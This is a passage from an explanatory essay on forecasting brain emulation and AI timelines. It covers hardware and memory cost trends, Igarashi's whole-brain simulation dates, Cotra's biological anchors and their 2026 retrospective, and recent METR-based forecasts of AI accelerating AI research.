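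The level 4 date of 2042, from the ordinary-computer trend, looks better. The same arithmetic cost about $19 million in 2025 and would fall to $1 million around 2040 if its cost halved every 3.5 years. This agreement is partly luck, because GPUs were far ahead of the ordinary-computer trend in 2010 but have since improved more slowly than that trend.

The memory forecast for 2019 was also wrong. Level 4 needs 8 PB of memory. Ordinary memory cost about $4 per gigabyte that year, so 8 PB would have cost roughly $30 million.

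The arrival date of brain emulation depends on factors such as the level of detail needed, the budget and the state of neuroscience. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, therefore simulated many possible futures by drawing values for such factors at random, with budgets ranging from $1 million to $1 billion. In these simulations, emulation has a significant chance of arriving before 2064 if it is feasible at all. It tends to arrive early when a coarse model of the brain is enough, and computing power is more often the obstacle when it arrives late. In other runs, a different technology causes the main delay.

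### Igarashi's dates for mouse, marmoset and human

Simulating a particular kind of brain takes measurements of that brain as well as hardware. Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (online 2024, print 2025) extrapolates trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, connectomics (the mapping of wiring) and large-scale recordings of neural activity. It projects a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later than 2044.

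A marmoset, a small monkey, has about 630 million neurons, nine times as many as a mouse. A human has about 136 times as many as a marmoset. If the largest brain that is feasible to simulate kept growing ninefold every ten years, simulating a human brain would become feasible in the mid-2060s. This estimate is a rough extension of Igarashi's dates, and falling scanning costs could change it a good deal.

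The human-scale runs, the Digital Brain in 2024 and CerebroSim in 2026, don't refute the projection. Igarashi writes that nobody had simulated a whole human brain by 2024 because there was too little computing power and too little data about the brain. The two runs made progress only on computing power, and only for simplified networks with randomly generated connections.

The Allen Institute and its partners simulated a mouse cortex in 2025, nine years before Igarashi's forecast date for the whole mouse brain. But that model covers only about an eighth of the mouse brain's roughly 71 million neurons, and a whole-brain version would also need data on many regions outside the cortex.

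### Repeating Moravec's forecast for memory and bandwidth

Most of these forecasts treat operations per second as the bottleneck. Bostrom, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, writes that "speed rather than memory seems to be the limiting factor", because Bostrom's 1998 estimate assumes a high firing rate. If each synapse carries 100 signals per second and takes up one byte, a computer needs at least 100 operations per second for every byte. With one signal per second and a 17-byte record for each synapse, as in current simulators, it needs 17 bytes for every operation per second, so memory becomes the bottleneck.

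Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. He noticed that this matched his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. A machine with this ratio can read its whole memory about once a second, so his estimates imply a bandwidth of about 100 terabytes per second.

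Top graphics cards no longer have that ratio. The RTX 5090 does about 3,300 operations per second per byte of memory. The next table repeats the $1,000 forecast for all three quantities, using the launch prices of the GTX 580 in 2010 ($499) and the RTX 5090 in 2025 ($1,999), without adjusting for inflation.

| Per $1,000 of graphics card | 2010 | 2025 | Doubling time | Moravec's brain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
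| 32-bit arithmetic | 3.2 teraFLOP/s | 52 teraFLOP/s | 3.5 years | 100 teraFLOP/s | 2028 |
| Memory | 3 GB | 16 GB | 5.9 years | 100,000 GB | About 2100 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.39 TB/s | 0.90 TB/s | 12 years | 100 TB/s | About 2100 |

Counting memory or bandwidth makes the forecast date roughly 70 years later. The trend is based on only two cards, so a forecast for 2100 should not be taken literally. But a gap remains even under the more generous assumption that memory per dollar doubles every four years, in which case $1,000 would not buy 100 terabytes until about 2075. If each synapse took 17 bytes, the date would be another 16 years later.

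Trends per chip look much faster than trends per dollar. The memory of NVIDIA's largest data-centre GPUs grew from 6 GB in 2011 to 288 GB in 2026, doubling every 2.7 years. Their bandwidth doubled every 2.2 years and their 32-bit arithmetic speed every 2.3. Epoch AI's 2023 survey of machine-learning chips also found a doubling time of 2.3 years for arithmetic speed, but about four years for memory and bandwidth. Memory has grown faster since then because large AI models, like brain simulations, need it.

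Customers pay for that growth, however: at November 2026 rents, a gigabyte cost slightly more on a B300 than on the older H100.

If a program that matches the brain's abilities needs only one terabyte of memory, a $1,000 card will be able to hold it in about 2060 if the trend in memory per dollar continues. Together, 32 of today's $2,000 cards already have that much memory, and they cost $64,000.

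### Cotra's shift from running a brain to training a model

Hardware that can run a brain-like program is of little use without the program. Carlsmith points out in his report for Open Philanthropy that training is a way around this, because it uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write directly. Systems that need more hardware to run also tend to need more to train, because a larger network takes more operations for each training example and usually needs more examples.

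Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built a forecast on that relationship. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the forecast separately estimates how much computation it would take to train TAI with 2020 methods and when someone could afford that much.

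For the first part, Cotra used several comparisons with biology, called anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10^24 operations a brain performs while a person grows up. It allows for more because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, the anchor's median is about 10^28 operations, and it has a weight of only 5% in the forecast.

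At the other extreme, Cotra counted the operations performed by the brains of all animals in evolutionary history. The estimates in between are for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and they vary with how far ahead the network has to plan, from seconds to years.

The second part calculates "effective compute" by multiplying three trends: how much companies will spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much more efficient training algorithms become. The resulting median date was in the early 2050s, and Cotra moved it to 2040 in 2022.

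A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year. The actual improvement was 3.0 times, according to Epoch AI's data. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold per year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

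Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model with the least research behind it. The estimate came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times per year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a general ability. Progress at the frontier of AI was in fact faster than on the old benchmark, where researchers had already made the easy improvements.

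Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had criticized the model for using fixed values for quantities like this one. Treating them as uncertain would have spread the forecast over a wider range of dates. With fixed values, the model gave a probability below 10% to timelines as short as today's typical forecast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that no such approach has appeared, and that shorter timelines now seem likely because the existing approach progressed faster than Cotra assumed.

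An updated version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, originally gave a median of 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, it gives 2030. That fits other current forecasts, but it can't yet count as a success because nobody knows the true date.

Efficient algorithms also explain how models became so capable with so little training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a hundredth of the lifetime anchor's median, but the anchor assumes 2020 algorithms. If efficiency tripled every year, 10^26 operations in 2026 were equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 in 2020, several times that median.

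### Do brain-level machines follow the hardware?

The third premise has the worst record. A supercomputer passed Bostrom's lower figure in 2005, but nobody had the software to make it think. Bostrom had guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012. In 2008 he added that no major breakthrough seemed to have occurred, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

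Kurzweil called powerful enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected researchers to get the software by reverse engineering the brain. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he bet $20,000 that an AI would pass as human by 2029. AI systems have come much closer to passing as human, but mostly by learning from human writing, without a detailed copy of the brain's circuits.

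A weaker form of the premise has held up better. Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do. Programs that read printed text became good when ordinary machines reached 10 MIPS, and programs that learned new fonts appeared at around 100 MIPS. He also expected supercomputers to process large training sets and distil the results into programs for much cheaper machines, which is close to how companies now build AI. More hardware has made AI better, but nothing special happened when computers reached the estimated power of a brain.

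Simulations are held back by a lack of data. A fruit fly's synapses fit in less than a gigabyte of memory, which a good desktop computer had in the early 2000s, but the fly's complete wiring diagram came out about twenty years later, in 2024. The data for a human brain may lag the hardware by a similar time. Schons writes that human-scale emulation within our lifetime depends on industrializing the whole process of neuroscience, much of which still happens in separate academic laboratories.

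AI could also reach human ability before hardware that can emulate a human brain becomes affordable, because it may need only a tiny fraction of the memory an emulation needs. The date when an emulation fits a given budget is therefore a poor guide to when AI will reach that level.

### What forecasters use now

Recent AI forecasts rely on measurements of AI systems instead of estimates of the brain. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, still measures progress in effective compute, as Cotra did, but sets the required amount differently. Its model first predicted when AI would replace a company's human programmers from "time horizons" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the longest tasks that AI can usually complete, measured by how long they take a person.

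This method has a serious weakness, because nobody knows how long a time horizon is long enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) added two other measures: AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI. They prefer uplift, and extrapolate the part above 1. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, for example, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year.

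The evidence changed sharply in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and that perhaps 80% of the speedup was due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.7, which is the speedup due to AI.

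Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher as arriving when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before the update, even the most optimistic of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

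Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, has also switched to this kind of evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI to roughly double its earlier pace. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

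These forecasts avoid the uncertainty about how the brain works, but they depend heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. A 1.3-fold speed-up would imply much less than a 3-fold one. Extrapolating the speed-up also assumes that research will keep accelerating even if chips, experiments or data become the bottleneck.

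*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines whether emulations could arrive early enough to help people manage the development of superintelligence. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and Igarashi is right about the human brain, emulations would arrive at least 17 years too late. AI researchers might also speed up neuroscience, in which case dates based on trends from before 2024 would be too late. They could write better simulators and trace neurons in images faster, but someone would still have to slice and scan a human brain.
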